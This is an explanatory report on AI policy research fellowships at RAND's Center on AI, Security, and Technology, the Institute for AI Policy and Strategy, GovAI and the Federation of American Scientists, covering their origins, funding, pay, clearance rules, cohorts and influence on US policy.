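# AI policy research fellowships at think tanks: RAND, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, and their influence on US policy

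## What these fellowships are and how they began

An AI policy research fellowship is a paid, fixed-term post at a think tank. The fellow studies how governments should deal with artificial intelligence, usually under a mentor who works on the subject. The two main American programs are recent. RAND, a large nonprofit research organization based in Santa Monica, California, invited applications for its Technology and Security Policy Fellowship in 2023. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a far smaller think tank that works on the most advanced AI systems and national security, took its first fellows in 2024. RAND has since merged its fellowship's first host, the Technology and Security Policy Center (TASP), with its Meselson Center, which dealt with biological threats, to form the Center on AI, Security, and Technology (CAST). RAND's *Site Map* now lists the fellowship under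 CAST.

### Research fellowships and placement fellowships

Press reports often lump these posts with placement fellowships, which place fellows in government offices or pay them to work there. Two nonprofits, the Horizon Institute for Public Service and TechCongress, run such programs. Both kinds of fellowship use the same job title and get some of their money from the same donor, but the work is different.

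A research fellow works for the think tank. At IAPS, mentors have much of the say over what fellows study. In its call for the first cohort, IAPS told applicants that they would work on their supervisor's agenda. RAND's fellows have more freedom. Jason Matheny, RAND's president, said in a 2023 interview with Jordan Schneider, *Matheny on RAND's Legacy and Future*, that fellows could decide how to spend about 80 percent of their time and would spend the other 20 percent on analysis for policymakers. Fellows at both think tanks typically produce reports, memos or briefings. The think tank publishes this work or takes it to officials, who are free to ignore it.

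A placement fellow works inside a government office, which assigns the work and receives the results, while someone else pays the salary. TechCongress designed its AI Security Fellowship to place experienced technologists in federal agencies for a year, starting in August or September 2024. They would work directly with agency leadership on tasks assigned to the agencies by the 2023 executive order on AI, and would follow the conduct rules that bind federal employees. Horizon's fellows in Congress have a similar position. Politico's autumn 2023 investigation *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* quoted a House Science Committee spokesperson as saying that the committee's Horizon fellow "works under the direction of policy staff."

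The categories overlap slightly, because Horizon also pays for fellows at think tanks, including RAND. The distinction still matters for any claim about influence. If a Horizon fellow in a senator's office helps draft a bill, RAND has not drafted it, even if one donor supports both organizations.

Placements also need a legal basis, which for many is the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970. The act allows universities and nonprofits to lend staff to federal agencies. *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* describes the law as letting a nonprofit such as Horizon pay the salary of a fellow who works on Capitol Hill or in the federal government. Research fellowships don't need the act because the fellows stay at the think tank. But a think tank is also a nonprofit, so it can use the act to lend its own researchers to the executive branch.

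### Contracts and gifts

RAND dates from just after the Second World War. By 2023, according to Schneider, it had nearly 2,000 employees and more than $350 million in annual revenue. Clients commission most of its research, and the largest clients are parts of the US government. Washington Technology's *2025 Top 100* (2025), a ranking of federal contractors, put RAND 99th, with about $263 million in contract revenue, $171 million of it from defense. RAND also runs four federally funded research and development centers, three for the Pentagon and one for the Department of Homeland Security. Matheny likened them to think tanks for particular parts of the government. The centers have steady funding and standing priorities, so RAND does not have to compete for each study separately.

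Matheny told Schneider that sponsors "own the question" and RAND owns the results. RAND's researchers do argue with sponsors about the question, and Matheny estimates that they persuade the sponsor to accept a better framing maybe a third of the time. This arrangement leaves no obvious way to study a subject that no sponsor has yet thought to ask about.

RAND's *How We're Funded* explains that the organization uses philanthropic money for questions that may be "too big, too complex, or too new" for clients to address. Advanced AI was such a question in 2023 and to a degree still is, since RAND describes much of CAST's research as independently initiated and supported by donors. The fellowship is therefore in a part of RAND that relies heavily on gifts, though RAND as a whole is funded mainly by government work. This combination is attractive to newcomers because the gifts fund time to think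 and the government work brings contact with officials. Matheny mentioned assistant secretaries of defense and of state as officials fellows might deal with on client projects.

IAPS has no comparable contract business. It reports that all of its funding comes from nonprofit philanthropies and individual donors, and that it takes no money from for-profit companies.

Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025, matters to the early history of nearly every organization named so far. Its money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find out how to do the most good. Many effective altruists work on global poverty or animal welfare. Others have concluded that they can do the most good by preventing a catastrophe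 from advanced AI, and Open Philanthropy made that one of its grantmaking areas. It gave money to RAND and IAPS, and in Politico's words it "effectively created" Horizon in 2022.

### Matheny and the RAND program

The RAND fellowship owes a good deal to the career of Matheny, who began in public health. According to RAND's *'The Future Could Be Brilliant'* (2022), he was working on HIV prevention in India when news came that scientists had built the polio virus in a test tube. He thought it was only a matter of time before somebody did the same with smallpox. He started reading about biotechnology and risk, and kept coming across the name of Andrew Marshall, a former RAND researcher who by then ran the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment. Matheny wrote to Marshall, who proposed a meeting and introduced him to the national security world.

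Matheny then joined the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which develops new technology for the US intelligence agencies, and became its director in 2015. Congress appointed him to the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018, according to the official *Jason Matheny Biography* (2023). He became the founding director of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University that opened in 2019 with a large Open Philanthropy grant. In 2021 he moved to the Biden White House, where he ran technology and security policy at both the National Security Council and the president's science office. RAND's trustees picked him from more than 200 candidates, and he took over in July 2022. He still held the post in March 2026, when RAND's *Matan Chorev Appointed Vice President and Director* (2026) announced a new head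 for the division that contains CAST.

Politico called Matheny "a luminary in the effective altruist community," and his stated hopes for the RAND job fit that description. He told RAND's own profile writer that he would like history to remember him for "reducing the risk of human extinction by .00000001 percent or greater." But he had also had a conventional career as a national security official, and had worked in both research and government. Either background could lead someone to start a fellowship of this kind, so it is hard to say which one led him to do it.

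In April 2023, Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million. Politico reported the gift as a grant to research "potential risks from advanced AI," but on Open Philanthropy's own page, those words name the grantmaking area the gift falls under. Open Philanthropy left the spending to the discretion of RAND's president, Matheny, who put the money towards a technology policy training program and a research fund. On that account, the donor was backing Matheny, whose earlier work it admired, in a field it cared about, and he decided to spend part of the money on training. It is unclear how much Open Philanthropy and RAND had discussed this beforehand.

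Later in 2023 Matheny told Schneider that RAND had just called for applications to its Technology and Security Policy Fellowship, which is almost certainly the training program's proper name. He presented it as rare in the research world, but RAND's Stanton Nuclear Security Fellows Program is very similar. It offers a year of independent research with up to one day a week on client projects, the same four-to-one split.

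RAND had hired few people during the pandemic, and Matheny also expected fellowships to help it recruit in AI and synthetic biology.

### The founding of IAPS

IAPS, by contrast, grew out of Rethink Priorities, a research group that advises foundations and nonprofits on how to do good with their money. In 2023 the group's AI Governance and Strategy Team became the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, with Peter Wildeford as a co-founder. Rethink Priorities (2023) reported that 29 percent of its spending that year went to animal welfare and 23 percent to AI, and listed work on shrimp welfare among its highlights. Its largest funder was Open Philanthropy. Unlike RAND, IAPS is not a separate legal entity. Rethink Priorities is its fiscal sponsor, which means that it lends IAPS its legal status as a registered charity and runs its administration. IAPS answers to the Rethink Priorities board.

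RAND was 75 years old when a new president added a training program, whereas IAPS planned to include training from the start. In its launch statement, *Introducing the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy*, IAPS said it aimed to reduce the risks of advanced AI through research that led to concrete recommendations and by strengthening coordination and "talent pipelines" across the field. Open Philanthropy listed "researcher development" among the costs that one of its grants to IAPS would cover.

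IAPS's first call for fellows closed in March 2024. It offered ten places on a three-month program, scheduled for July 8 to October 11, that was mostly remote but included two weeks together in Washington. IAPS said the goal was to give fellows the skills and connections needed for a longer career in AI governance. To keep selection fair, it judged applications mainly on anonymized written answers and asked candidates not to seek meetings with hiring staff.

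Twelve people took part, and their backgrounds varied. According to IAPS, Christian Chung had spent more than a decade as a foreign affairs analyst for the US government, Rida Fayyaz had managed engineering projects at Tesla and Apple, and Tao Burga had just finished a bachelor's degree at Brown. Several worked on European rather than American policy. IAPS gained a closer link to Washington afterwards, when Jenny Marron, who had served at the National Security Council and the State Department, joined the staff in October 2024. She later became executive director, as IAPS announced in *The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy Appoints Jenny Marron*.

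### The shortage of expertise

Founders and funders give much the same reason for all these programs: the government has too few people who understand the technology. The argument predates the current wave of AI and is not unique to effective altruists. In 2020 the Pentagon started a placement fellowship for eight people, intended to close a gap in technological knowledge among senior policymakers (The Sociable, 2020). TechCongress wanted its fellows to build the agencies' internal capacity on AI. Politico found that both supporters and critics of Open Philanthropy's network agreed it had grown largely because Washington had so few staff with technical expertise.

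Nobody in these accounts estimates the size of the shortage, and most of the people who say it exists run or fund a program that would relieve it. The critics' agreement that there is a shortage is therefore stronger evidence than the founders' claims. The critics disagree with the founders about who should fill the gap. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who helped write the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told Politico that the network was "planting various people in various places with appropriate funding."

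The shortage is a better argument for placement fellowships than for research fellowships. A placement fellow gives a government office an extra expert on the first day. A research fellow helps less directly, by supplying analysis from outside and perhaps by taking a government job later. Members of the first IAPS cohort more often went on to another policy organization than to a US government office. Of the twelve, only Christopher Covino was set to work at a US federal agency after the program, and he had already been advising that agency. Three joined The Future Society, a nonprofit that had supervised fellows' projects, and Chung went on to the RAND fellowship. The cohort was small and international, and these outcomes were reported only months after it finished, so they are weak evidence of where its members will be in ten years.

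Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder and executive director, told Politico that ideally every relevant government office would have permanent in-house experts on emerging technologies, partly so that corporate lobbyists could not overpower it. He hoped for a day when programs like his "are no longer necessary." That day does not look close, since IAPS advertised ten places in 2024 and *AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027* gives the expected size of its next cohort as up to 45.

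## How the RAND fellowship works

Both undergraduates and mid-career professionals can apply for the RAND fellowship, according to *Fellows, Center on AI, Security, and Technology*, a listing on effectivealtruism.org that gives the terms as of May 2026. The listing carries a notice that AI generated its text, so it is a reasonable guide but less authoritative than RAND's own wording.

### Terms, pay and work

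A fellowship typically lasts six months, and RAND can renew it for up to three years. Fellows work full- or part-time. They can work remotely or from a RAND office in the United States or Britain, though RAND prefers San Francisco or Washington. Fellows in the United States get a stipend of $40,000 to $200,000, plus help with health and dental insurance. Pay in Britain depends on experience.

The stipend figures are almost certainly annual. If they covered only six months, the best-paid fellows would earn at a rate of $400,000 a year, more than double the top salary in RAND's 2026 listings for AI policy residents. The bottom of the range, $40,000, is low even for a full year. RAND's *Graduate Student Summer Associate Program* (2023), since updated for 2027, lists intern pay of about $15,000 for twelve weeks, or roughly $65,000 a year. The $40,000 figure is probably for students, and That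 Black Chemist's *Students Can Earn Up to $40,000 Through Prestigious Policy Fellowship* presented it as the most they could earn.

Some fellows are much more senior. Michael Aird was a co-director of IAPS until November 2023 and had earlier held positions at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. IAPS's *Michael Aird* lists him as a RAND Technology and Security Policy Fellow. People who have already helped run a think tank do not need a way into the field, so for them the fellowship is closer to an ordinary fixed-term research job.

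The typical term has become shorter. The 2025 version of *Technology and Security Policy Fellows*, a listing on the same site, said fellowships usually started at one year, with up to two more possible. By February 2026, the listing gave six months as the usual length. The maximum is still three years, so the main change is that RAND and the fellow decide sooner whether to continue. This lets a student find out with a shorter commitment whether policy work suits them. But six months is not long for research, especially if a fellow takes two months to settle on a question.

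RAND's policy experts mentor the fellows, though the listings don't show how often they meet. When the fellowship was called TASP, fellows could also spend up to one day a week on client-sponsored research, the same split Matheny described in 2023.

Fellows may now have less freedom over the other four days. The 2025 listing offered "in-depth, independent research" on an area of technology and security policy, but in the two later versions fellows work within the center's own research areas. The latest version also leaves out the day of client work. Both later texts are AI-written summaries that could have dropped details, so they are weak evidence that the program has changed.

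RAND does not publish the number of fellows or the acceptance rate. It does for its summer internship, which attracts several hundred applicants a year. RAND makes offers to fewer than 10 percent of them and expects to place about 15 to 20 students in 2027. RAND's *Staff* page for CAST's leadership lists an operations lead for talent but no fellows. The fellows may not form a cohort, since people on renewable six-month terms could start and leave at any time. RAND's *Stanton Nuclear Security Fellows Program*, by contrast, starts each September. The missing numbers make the fellowship's influence harder to judge, because the program could have a handful of fellows or fifty.

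### The clearance requirement

Applicants do not need to have a government security clearance, which is official permission to see classified information, but they must be able to obtain and maintain one. Few undergraduates could already have a clearance, because people in the United States cannot apply on their own. A government agency, or an organization that does classified work for an agency, has to sponsor them for a job that requires a clearance.

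The sponsored person fills in a long questionnaire about past addresses, jobs, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and any criminal record. Investigators check the answers, and the government then decides whether to grant a clearance. "Obtain" covers the process up to that decision. "Maintain" covers the years afterwards, when the government keeps checking clearance holders and can withdraw a clearance if, for example, the holder conceals a foreign contact. RAND cannot know in advance whether an applicant will get and keep a clearance, so at the application stage the rule works mainly as a test of citizenship or residence, with a warning to anyone who expects trouble in a background check.

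US and UK citizens pass that test, as do people of other nationalities who have lived in the UK for at least twelve months. Anyone applying to work in the UK also needs the right to work there. The rule differs between the two countries because the US government, with rare exceptions, gives clearances only to its own citizens, while the British government can clear foreign residents. British checks for the higher levels of clearance usually cover five or ten years of a person's life, so some people who meet RAND's twelve-month rule might still not get a clearance.

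The rule excludes most foreigners who live in the United States, including permanent residents. A Canadian engineer who has spent two years in London can apply, but one who has spent ten years in San Francisco cannot unless they also qualify through Britain. Many of the people who build AI systems in America come from abroad, so the rule excludes many people with the technical knowledge that the founders of these programs say Washington lacks.

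RAND is less strict about most of the comparable staff jobs. Its listings for AI policy residents describe the ability to get a US security clearance as preferred but not required, and RAND's *AI Policy Research Resident, Associate / Specialist* adds that this includes US citizenship. Wildeford wrote in *Now is a great time to get a career in AI policy* that the RAND staff roles then on offer were open to non-Americans. However, RAND did require the ability to get a clearance for at least one research post in Washington. The job board ClearanceJobs tagged RAND's *AI Policy Research Resident*, a July 2025 listing, with two Energy Department clearances, although RAND's own text only expressed a preference.

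Oddly, an undergraduate fellow must be eligible for a security clearance, while a resident with a PhD need not be. RAND may have set this requirement because it saw the fellowship as preparation for government service. The 2025 listing described the fellowship as developing new generations of "policy analysts and implementors", and an implementor in a national security office would normally need a clearance. A less likely reason is the day of client work, since some of RAND's government clients commission classified studies, but residents may also work with clients.

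### From TASP to CAST

The merger that created CAST took effect on October 1, 2025. RAND said in its announcement that TASP studied how "dual-use" technologies, which have both beneficial and dangerous uses, affect global competition and threats. This overlapped with the Meselson Center's work on biology, because AI tools that help biologists design drugs might also help someone design a weapon. The 2025 listing put the fellowship under both biosecurity and AI, so it already covered both fields before the merger.

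By the summer of 2026 CAST had more than 75 people, and it divides its work into eight research areas. Three of these are purely about biology or where it meets AI:

- Bioresilience is the study of how a society could withstand a catastrophic outbreak, for instance by detecting new pathogens early and protecting essential workplaces.
- Mirror biology deals with "mirror life", a potential form of life built from mirror-image versions of biological molecules, which might endanger humans, animals and plants.
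- AIxBio covers the misuse of AI in biotechnology. It includes Canary, a joint project with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models.

The other five areas are about AI:

- Compute researchers estimate how much processing power the most advanced systems need, and how governments could use it as a policy instrument.
- AI security covers both the protection of advanced AI systems and their capabilities in cyberattack and defense.
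- AI and energy is about the electricity that AI requires.
- Technology policy and governance staff develop and criticize specific legal and policy options, sometimes at short notice for officials.
- The AI Analysts project aims to build AI systems that can do CAST's own research "at machine speed and scale", a slightly awkward neighbor for a program that trains human analysts.

Research on the geopolitics of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work, seems to have moved to another part of RAND. In July 2025 TASP was recruiting for a team on the subject, but RAND now has a separate Center for the Geopolitics of AGI, alongside CAST in its Global and Emerging Risks division. A newcomer who wants to study how AGI would affect relations between the great powers may therefore find the colleagues with the most relevant work outside the fellowship's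 host center.

### Residents and associates

CAST also hires people for fixed-term research jobs that resemble fellowships. The main one is the AI policy residency. RAND's *AI Policy Resident* (2026), posted in April, offers a salary, health, life and disability insurance, a savings plan and paid time off. Fellows instead get a stipend and some help with insurance, which suggests they are not RAND employees, although the fellowship listings do not specify their legal status.

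| | Fellow, May 2026 | Resident, July 2025 | Resident, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Typically six months, renewable up to three years | One year, renewable up to three | Three years, possibly renewable |
| Pay | $40,000–$200,000 | $115,400–$246,600 | $110,900–$183,300 |
| Least experience accepted | Undergraduate | PhD, or master's and three years' work, or bachelor's and five | PhD, or master's and three years' work, or bachelor's and five |
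| Ability to get a clearance | Required | Preferred | Preferred |

In mid-2025, RAND's residencies and fellowships both usually began with a one-year term and could be extended to three years. RAND told prospective residents that it had chosen a one-year appointment "to create the urgency needed to drive ambitious change" in a fast-moving field. Less than a year later, it was offering residents three years from the start, while the typical fellowship had shrunk to six months. These changes distinguish the fellowship more clearly as a trial period for people who do not yet hold a job like the residency.

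Pay is a poor guide to seniority, because the best-paid fellow can earn more than any resident on the 2026 scale. The 2025 listing went higher because it included an "expert" level. RAND dropped that level from the 2026 listings and lowered the ranges for the rest. The top salary for an associate-level resident, for example, fell from $167,300 to $152,500.

Residents and fellows differ more clearly in their duties. Residents lead or contribute to projects, follow legal and policy developments, brief outside audiences and support senior staff. One of the 2026 listings also includes responding to urgent questions and helping to shape CAST's research agenda. RAND prefers resident candidates who have mentored or led other researchers, so a resident might well supervise the kind of work that a junior fellow is learning to do. Residents are there mainly to carry out the center's work. Fellows contribute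 too, but the listings present their posts as a chance to learn.

At RAND, "associate" is the lower of the two levels at which CAST now hires residents, but it has also been the title of a separate, more junior job. A 2025 listing for an *AI Policy Research Associate* gave a salary range of about $47,000 to $156,000, and RAND advertised for a *Technical AI Policy Associate* in summer 2025. Both jobs were fixed-term and open to part-timers. Of CAST's staff jobs, they were the closest to the lower end of the fellowship.

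RAND's application form for the 2025 residency gives some idea of what the center looks for. RAND asked for a resume, a writing sample and a cover letter with two short answers. The first, under 200 words, explained the candidate's career goals. The second, under 300 words, proposed a research direction, including the questions, the methods, the months of work needed and the policy decisions it might inform. Candidates also had to name their main uncertainties about the idea and how they would deal with them. The exercise favors people who can start with a decision that somebody in government has to make and work back to a research question. It is unclear whether fellowship applicants faced the same exercise.

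### After RAND

According to the same 2025 listing, TASP alumni had gone on to work at places including the National Security Council, the Defense Department, Congress and the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs US export controls. Others had joined the American and British government AI safety institutes, the European Union's AI Office or the AI companies Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI.

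RAND wrote this impressive list to attract applicants. It gives no numbers and does not separate former fellows from residents and other staff, so readers cannot tell from it how likely a fellow is to end up in government. They also cannot tell how much the fellowship helped, since people such as Aird had already begun their careers when they arrived.

In its 2025 and 2026 listings, RAND also mentions possible longer-term employment at RAND for residents. It does not mention this in the fellowship listings, though they direct readers to staff positions.

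### Whether RAND still takes fellows

The evidence on whether the fellowship still accepts applicants is mixed. RAND's site map still listed it in August 2026, after the merger, but this shows only that the fellowship had a web page. CAST's own page is a better guide to recruitment. In both July and October 2026, its "Get Involved" section directed applicants to staff roles in the United States and Europe and mentioned students at the RAND School of Public Policy, but did not mention the fellowship.

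RAND's *Educational Opportunities* page did not list the fellowship in late November 2026 either. This is weaker evidence, because the page also left out the Faculty Leaders Program, which is on the site map, and had already left out the fellowship in July.

RAND has not announced on any of these pages that the fellowship has closed. It may have paused recruitment, or it may take fellows through a less public route. Most likely, it is not openly recruiting fellows at present and prefers to hire residents and other staff. If so, students and recent graduates lose the most, because a resident with only a bachelor's degree needs five years of relevant work, and RAND's summer internship is for graduate students, generally in their second year or later.

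## The IAPS fellowship and similar short programs

RAND may have stopped taking fellows, but IAPS plans to take more than ever. Its next cohort runs from February 22 to May 14, 2027. IAPS has published the timetable and terms in enough detail to follow a fellow through the whole program.

### The Spring 2027 cohort

*Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) AI Policy Fellowship 2027 (Fully-funded)* (Ogar, 2026) gives September 27, 2026 as the application deadline. IAPS aimed to reply by mid-October. Applicants who passed the first round then did a written task and recorded a short interview, followed by a live interview in November. IAPS expected to finish selecting fellows by early December, which left successful applicants about eleven weeks to arrange leave from work and, if they lived abroad, a visa for the trip to Washington.

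Thousands of people apply to the IAPS fellowship, which is probably why applicants do a recorded interview before the live one. IAPS looks mainly for good judgment and an aptitude for understanding what AI will lead to. Applicants don't need technical expertise or policy experience, though government experience, particularly in the United States, is a strong plus. IAPS also values research and writing skills but doesn't require them, because some fellows do no research.

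IAPS then asks the people it has chosen which projects and mentors they prefer, and looks for a match among its own researchers and its wider network. Mentors have the final say on whether to work with a fellow. Most fellows join their mentor's existing work. In each cohort, a few fellows with a strong idea and the skills to work independently can pursue their own project if a supervisor supports it.

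A fellow's mentor may work at another organization. IAPS's featured mentors for 2026 included Onni Aarne, who leads its compute policy research, as well as Caroline Jeanmaire of The Future Society and Mauricio Baker, a researcher at RAND and Oxford. Baker supervises projects on how countries could verify that others are complying with an AI agreement. IAPS would pay a fellow on one of these projects, but a RAND researcher would supervise the work, so it would be hard to say which think tank deserves credit for any result.

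All fellows, including remote ones, must spend the first two weeks in Washington, from February 22 to March 5. They meet their supervisors, take training on AI systems and policy, and work on their project plans. They also go to roundtables, policy briefings and informal gatherings. IAPS helps pay for travel and accommodation. In exceptional cases it lets fellows start a few weeks late, but they miss some or all of the time in Washington.

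Fellows then work on their projects for ten weeks. Each week they meet their mentor and have a coaching session with an IAPS coordinator on their project, career plans and productivity. IAPS staff also give feedback, for instance at weekly sessions on work in progress. Fellows present their projects in the final week.

Fellows can apply during the program to stay past its May 14 end date, and more than half of the previous cohort extended by 4 to 12 weeks. The longest extension doubles the program to 24 weeks, close to the six months of a typical RAND fellowship.

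### Research and Applied tracks

IAPS offers two tracks. A fellow on the Research track spends the program on one substantial piece of policy research, with the goal of producing publishable work. The fellow and supervisor agree on the research question in the first weeks, and the fellow then leads the analysis and writing, with regular feedback. The track suits people who want to work as policy researchers, or to find out whether they could.

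Fellows on the Applied track do more practical work, often on several projects whose demands change with events. Past fellows have run policy workshops, helped evaluate grant applications and collaborated on policy memos. IAPS recommends the track to people with useful skills from government, operations, event organizing or grantmaking, and to researchers who want to move out of research. Applicants can express interest in both tracks and let IAPS choose.

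Yvette Bourcicot's 2026 project was similarly practical, although IAPS does not say which track it was in. Bourcicot worked with The Future Society to help implement state AI safety laws, and brought senior people together to develop tools and policy for verification.

The Applied track doesn't fit the usual idea of a research fellowship well, since its fellows work for a think tank but don't necessarily do research. Their influence is also harder to trace than that of a report, which has a date, an author and recommendations that someone can compare with what a government later did. A workshop may change an official's mind without leaving a record.

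### Pay and location

Fellows will receive $18,000 for the twelve weeks and Senior Fellows $24,000. Over a full year, those rates would come to $78,000 and $104,000, well within RAND's range. Participants who work in Washington or London throughout get another $3,000. IAPS also offers access to healthcare benefits and $500 for professional development. It can arrange part-time work for exceptional candidates, with the stipend reduced in proportion.

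This is good pay for an undergraduate but a pay cut for most software engineers. The extra $3,000 is about $1,000 a month, less than the rent on most apartments in Washington or London. The in-person option is therefore easier for people who already live in one of those cities or can stay with someone there.

Washington is probably the better location for fellows. Fellows there get a desk, a daily lunch and regular events, and IAPS says they call their relationships with other fellows one of the most valuable parts of the program. London has an office but fewer organized activities. IAPS does not sponsor visas, so the Washington track is open only to people who already have the right to work in the United States. Others can work remotely from many countries. They still need a visa for the first two weeks if their nationality requires one, and IAPS will supply only an invitation letter.

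### Growth since 2024

The 2024 IAPS fellowship was scheduled to last fourteen weeks, and every cohort since then has had a twelve-week schedule. NGOBOX's *Applications Invited for IAPS AI Policy Fellowship 2025* gave that year's dates as September 1 to November 21. The next cohort was scheduled to run from June 1 to August 21, 2026, according to a notice on a Rutgers job board, starting nine months after the 2025 cohort.

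IAPS offered Fellows $15,000 and Senior Fellows $22,000 in both of those cohorts. For 2027, it has raised the Fellow stipend by 20 percent and the Senior Fellow stipend by 9 percent. It has also added London as a location, whereas the two earlier calls offered only Washington or remote work.

IAPS had 12 fellows in 2024 and 29 in 2025, and it published biographies of 28 for 2026. It expects to choose up to 45 for Spring 2027, depending on the quality and mix of applicants.

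Demand has grown far beyond that. IAPS (2025) reported picking the 29 from over 5,600 applicants, or about one in 190. But many applicants may have had only a passing interest in AI policy, since applying online takes little effort and sites that collect opportunities from around the world advertise the program widely. Ogar listed it under Africa and put "Fully-funded" in the headline.

Even if only one applicant in twenty was suitable, IAPS could have filled the 2025 cohort more than nine times over. This complicates the claim that government lacks people who understand AI. Many people want to enter the field, and the shortage may be of mentors, money and jobs for them. There could also be a shortage of people with rare skills, such as detailed knowledge of chip manufacturing, which a large number of applications would not fix.

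Tough selection also makes the fellowship's effect harder to measure. Someone who beats 190 other applicants would probably have done well without IAPS. A fair test would compare fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place, but IAPS has not published such a comparison.

### Who the 2026 fellows were

IAPS calls the program a way to develop a career in AI policy, and the last cohort included people at very different career stages. In the call for that cohort, On Think Tanks' *Summer 2026 IAPS AI Policy Fellowship*, IAPS mentioned past fellows with decades of experience and others who were halfway through an undergraduate degree. IAPS's *2026 AI Policy Fellows* shows that the last cohort also included both kinds of fellow.

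Ten of the 28 were Senior Fellows, and eight of those had worked for a government, served in the armed forces or held political office. Bourcicot had been a principal deputy assistant secretary of the US Army, and Calvin Duff had spent ten years in the British Foreign Office. The other two were Robert Greer, a professor of public administration at Texas A&M University, and Gabriela Ramos, a former assistant director-general of UNESCO who had led its global agreement on AI ethics.

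The 18 other Fellows were generally earlier in their careers. Ten were students, ranging from Randy Chang, who was in the second year of a degree at the University of North Carolina, to doctoral researchers. Two had been career officials. Jack He helped set up Australia's AI Safety Institute, and Tom Steer spent six years in the British government. At least two more had worked for shorter periods in Congress or the Pentagon.

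About a dozen of the 28 had studied or worked in computing, engineering or data science. They included a satellite systems engineer, a bioengineer and a Marine Corps pilot with a degree in systems engineering. Only three had law degrees or were studying for one, surprisingly few for a policy program, and three were philosophers. The groups overlap. Duff, for example, built neural networks at a NASA research center before joining the Foreign Office.

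Because this cohort is senior, the fellowship can plausibly influence government without adding to its staff, if fellows take what they learn back to work. Many Senior Fellows already know government and come to learn about AI, whereas founders of these programs usually talk about moving people who understand AI into public service. Ben Carroll's biography, for instance, lists a current job at the UK AI Security Institute, and Fabio Garcia's lists a current role in the Marine Corps.

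Fellows who attend more than one program also complicate counts of alumni in government, because each program can count the same person. At least six members of the 2026 cohort had previously taken part in another AI fellowship or research program. Duff came to IAPS after a winter fellowship at GovAI, another AI policy think tank, and Severin Field had just finished MATS, a program that trains AI safety researchers. If Duff later advises a minister, both IAPS and GovAI could reasonably list that as an alumnus's achievement, and a combined total would count it twice.

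### GovAI's Washington fellowship

GovAI, originally the Centre for the Governance of AI, began at Yale in 2016 and is now an independent nonprofit. It ran three-month fellowships in Britain before announcing a Washington version in *DC Fellowship 2025/26*. The next cohort will meet from January 18 to April 9, 2027, and GovAI has already taken applications for another that starts in June.

GovAI's *DC Winter Fellowship 2027* offers terms very close to those at IAPS. It pays $21,000 for twelve weeks, the same as an ordinary IAPS fellow in Washington will get. GovAI offered $18,000 in its first Washington call for applications. The fellowship also provides a desk and weekday lunches and, like IAPS, accepts only people who already have the right to work in the United States. Unlike IAPS, it pays everyone at the same rate and has no remote option.

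Fellows have more control over their subject than at IAPS. They spend two weeks exploring AI policy, then settle on a research proposal with advice from a supervisor. They can produce a report, white paper, journal article, op-ed or blog post. This gives fellows who arrive without a question more time to find one, but leaves only ten weeks for the research.

GovAI's selection process relies more on tests. Applicants submit a written application, and some then take an automated abstract reasoning test that lasts about 20 minutes. GovAI invites the best candidates to a paid work test, then holds interviews and checks references. The reasoning test may help talented applicants with thin resumes, but it is a poor measure of whether they can explain chip policy to a busy congressional aide.

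Cohorts have about 20 members. GovAI's *DC Summer Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026) features 16 fellows from a variety of professions and academic disciplines.

GovAI puts much more emphasis on party politics than IAPS does. In its first Washington call for applications, it invited people with a broad set of political perspectives. By the time of its *DC Summer Fellowship 2026*, it was calling the program "bipartisan" and promising good-faith debate across political lines. It had also added two right-of-center think tanks, the Heritage Foundation and the Foundation for American Innovation, to the list of places where its staff and alumni had worked. It had dropped history, sociology and philosophy from its list of relevant subjects and added cybersecurity, biosecurity and China studies.

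These changes are sensible for a program that aims to be useful in Washington under a Republican president. They only reflect GovAI's intentions, though, and GovAI has not published a political breakdown of its fellows.

GovAI also runs a free twelve-week course for people who already work on policy in the US government or at think tanks. It takes five hours a week, with classes after working hours. If officials know too little about AI, teaching them is a more direct solution than training outsiders who may not enter government.

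### The FAS policy entrepreneurship fellowship

The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a nonprofit founded by atomic scientists in 1945, designed its *AI Safety Policy Entrepreneurship Fellowship* for people who intend to keep their jobs. The fellowship runs from September 30, 2026 to February 28, 2027, takes an average of five hours a week and pays $5,000, or between $45 and $50 an hour. At IAPS, a Senior Fellow who works 40 hours a week earns about $50 an hour and an ordinary Fellow about $37.50.

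"Policy entrepreneurship" means finding a moment when a policy could change, building a coalition and persuading the decision-makers. FAS therefore wants applicants to arrive with a specific problem in frontier AI safety and a practical idea for solving it. They must also have thought about which institutions would need to act. IAPS and GovAI help fellows find a project after they arrive, but FAS has little time to do that in a program of little more than 100 hours.

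Each fellow publishes a memo that sets out the policy and a strategy for reaching the people who would carry it out. FAS provides training, an editor, monthly meetings with a staff mentor, and group check-ins twice a month. It planned a four-day retreat in California in November and an event in Washington in late February, where fellows would present their memos to policymakers. The fellow with the most specific and actionable memo and advocacy plan may get an extra $1,000.

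FAS now requires less work from fellows than it did from its previous AI safety cohort. The 2025 *AI Safety Policy Entrepreneurship Fellowship*, which FAS ran with the Aspen Institute, had the same pay and weekly hours but required at least three products, a progress report and a portfolio of the fellow's work. *Policy Ideas for a Safer AI Future* (Stephenson, Langevin and Gerhardt, 2025) lists six fellows and contains six memos. The current requirement of one memo and a plan seems more realistic for five hours a week.

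More than 3,700 people applied this time, according to FAS's *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026). If FAS took six fellows again, it accepted about one in every 600 applicants. Applications closed on September 7 and the program began on September 30, so FAS had just over three weeks to choose. It seems unlikely that its staff could have read every proposal closely in that time, and luck probably played a part in who was selected.

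The 3,700 FAS applicants are in one way better evidence of serious interest than the 5,600 at IAPS, because FAS asked for a developed policy idea. But FAS applicants did not have to consider giving up a job for three months. Some people may have applied to both, so the total could be fewer than 9,300 people.

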